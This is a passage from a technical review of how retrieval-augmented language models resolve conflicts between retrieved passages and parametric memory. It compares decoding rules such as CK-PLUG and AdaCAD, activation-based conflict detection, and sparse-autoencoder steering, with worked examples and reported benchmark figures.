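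This example uses the passage that gives Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and assumes that Paris and Néma are the only possible answers. All four probability columns show the probability of Paris. The values in the first two are invented, and those in the last two follow from the rules.

| Effect of the passage | Without passage | With passage | CK-PLUG, automatic | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
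| Moderate | 90% | 50% | 69% | 42% |
| Strong | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.2% |

In the first row, the two rules push in opposite directions on the same evidence, and this is no accident of the numbers. With its threshold at zero, automatic CK-PLUG acts only when H(with) is greater than H(without), so w is always above one half. Its score can be rewritten as

(1 − w) × log p(with) + (2w − 1) × log p(without),

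so whenever it intervenes, it adds weight to memory. AdaCAD's D is never negative, so it can only push towards the passage. Both vary the strength of the push, but neither chooses its direction.

The second row shows a more dangerous failure, in which a convincing false passage makes the model confident in the false answer. CK-PLUG therefore detects no conflict and does not change the answer, while AdaCAD makes the model even more confident in it.

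The probabilities could be exactly the same if the answers were malaria and cholera instead of Paris and Néma, but this time the passage is right. Any rule that uses only these two sets of probabilities must treat both cases alike. Adding more measurements of the same probabilities doesn't help. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes CoCoA, which combines another measure of divergence with the change in entropy and how sharply the passage-based prediction peaks. In *FIDES*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) vary the adjustment by token, but they treat ignoring the passage as the error to fix.

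AdaCAD mainly improves on ordinary context-aware decoding by doing less damage when the sources agree. Wang and colleagues tested Llama3-70B on passages that contradicted its memory and on passages edited to match it.

| Method | Contradicting passages | Matching passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| Context-aware decoding | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

Across four models and six question-answering datasets, AdaCAD beat ordinary decoding by a reported average of 2.4 points. Nearly all of that gain came from NQ-Swap, where AdaCAD's score rose by 10 to 15 points and a higher score means repeating more false answers. On the other five datasets, the average gain was about 0.2 points.

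### Recognising inadequate evidence

A system might avoid choosing a source if it could tell that its evidence was inadequate. *Knowing Before Answering* tests whether a model's activations show this before it writes anything. The researchers gave 16 models questions with five documents each. Each of the 2,391 questions had three versions. In the first, one document contained the answer, and the model was supposed to give it. In the second, no document contained the answer, and the model was supposed to refuse. In the third, two documents gave different answers, and the model was supposed to report the conflict. The questions used invented names so that the models could not answer from parametric memory.

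A simple classifier used the activation at the last token of the prompt, taken from whichever layer worked best, usually in the middle of the model. It chose the right category 69% to 91% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Prompting the models to answer, refuse or report a conflict mostly gave accuracy close to chance. Small models tended to answer everything, and larger ones refused too often. The one reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, reached 82% with either its best prompt or the classifier, so the classifier's advantage may shrink in models that reason before answering.

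Classifiers that read only the text scored 36% to 37%, which suggests that the activations contain more than obvious differences in wording. But the classifiers that read activations could be detecting near-duplicates instead of contradictions, because one document in the conflict version is an edited copy of another, and none of the three versions contains two copies that agree. These classifiers transferred well to RAGTruth, a separate set of RAG replies, scoring 84% to 92% across four model families, but that doesn't show whether the conflict category depends on duplicates.

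*Knowing Before Answering* also tries to use the signal. Copying an activation from one version into another often changed the classifier's readings in later layers, but only partly influenced the text the model wrote. Steering towards refusal or conflict reporting also gave only partial control in the paper's 80-example test. Detecting that a reply should mention a conflict appears to be easier than making the model mention it.

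Detecting a conflict also doesn't identify which document is false. Yang and colleagues found that conflicts between documents were detectable in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. But on questions where one document was misinformation, GPT-5 gave the correct answer only 61.5% of the time, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 54.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.6%. Gao, Zhang and colleagues report in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* that a linear boundary can separate conflicting and matching states of knowledge inside a model. That would be enough to warn a user that the sources disagree, which may be more useful than choosing between them poorly.

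### Features for passage, memory and refusal

Xin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, looked for these decisions among the features of sparse autoencoders trained on Llama-3.1-8B. They collected replies based on the passage, replies based on memory, refusals and non-refusals. For each feature, they computed

separation = share of target replies where it is active − share of contrasting replies where it is active.

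A feature active in 70% of passage-based replies and 20% of memory-based ones would score 0.5. The researchers then steered the model by adding a multiple of one high-scoring feature's direction to the activation at the last token. They had chosen the multiple that worked best for that feature on separate examples. The strongest features were most common in the middle layers.

Many individual features turned memory-based answers into passage-based ones, or refusals into answers, nearly 100% of the time. Randomly chosen features worked much less well. The best features also worked in the instruction-tuned model and with longer contexts, but only those from early layers still had the expected effect when the researchers changed the prompt.

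This control is precise, but a person chooses which feature to amplify. Separation measures which source the model is using, not which one it should use. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which company used Saint Helena as an important port. From parametric memory, the model correctly answers the East India Company, but a passage about the island's economy mentions the British government. Steering towards the passage makes the model answer "British government". By the paper's definition this is a success, because the answer now matches the passage.

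One could combine SHIFT with such features by training a gate to select which one to amplify. The gate would still need training examples that show when a document is false.

### Is confidence informative on average?

A model can be very confident in an outdated memory, such as Argentina's title, because confidence reflects how firmly the model holds a fact, not whether the fact is true. Developers can reply that no signal is perfect and that firmly held memories are right more often than weak ones, which is surely true for stable facts such as capitals.

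The best evidence for this reply comes from CK-PLUG's automatic mode. Bi and colleagues tested it with ordinary retrieval on six tasks and four models, with no deliberately false passages. It beat plain retrieval in 20 of the 24 comparisons, and the average gain was about 1.3 points on the four tasks scored by accuracy. So adding weight to memory when a passage makes the model less confident seems to help more often than it hurts, though the average gain is small.

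Li and colleagues later tested CK-PLUG, with less encouraging results. CK-PLUG raised Qwen3-1.7B's average by 7 points but lowered Qwen3-8B's by nearly 6. One would expect a loss from a rule that adds weight to memory when the passages are right, but the gain on the smaller model must have another cause.

Whether a signal is good enough also depends on how often the passages are wrong. Consider only conflicts in which exactly one source is right, and let a be the share in which it is the passage. Suppose a gate switches to memory on a share h of the false passages and, by mistake, on a share e of the true ones. Then

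accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × h.

Always following the passage would score a, so the gate is worth using only if

h / e > a / (1 − a).

A gate with h = 60% and e = 20% scores 70% when half the passages are right, compared with 50% for always following them. When 90% are right, the gate scores 78%, compared with 90% for always following them. Always following the passages scores higher once more than 75% of them are right. SHIFT's gates were trained on about equal numbers of both kinds of conflict, a mix that favours switching far more than a good search engine's results would.

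A developer could avoid many mistaken switches by having the gate override a passage only when the memory is very firm. But the remaining mistakes would come from firm, false memories, such as outdated facts that were once widely reported, and people often add retrieval to correct these.

A better signal would have to come from something other than confidence. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two encoders to separate a passage's relevance from its factual consistency, and separately estimates whether the model can answer without the passage. Separating relevance from consistency would at least address the confusion between off-topic and false passages in SHIFT's training data. Publication dates, the identity of the source and agreement with independent documents could also help. SHIFT's gates could in principle learn to use a date or a publisher's name in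 the prompt, because their input activations carry information about the whole text. CK-PLUG and AdaCAD could benefit only if the model's probabilities already reflected such clues.
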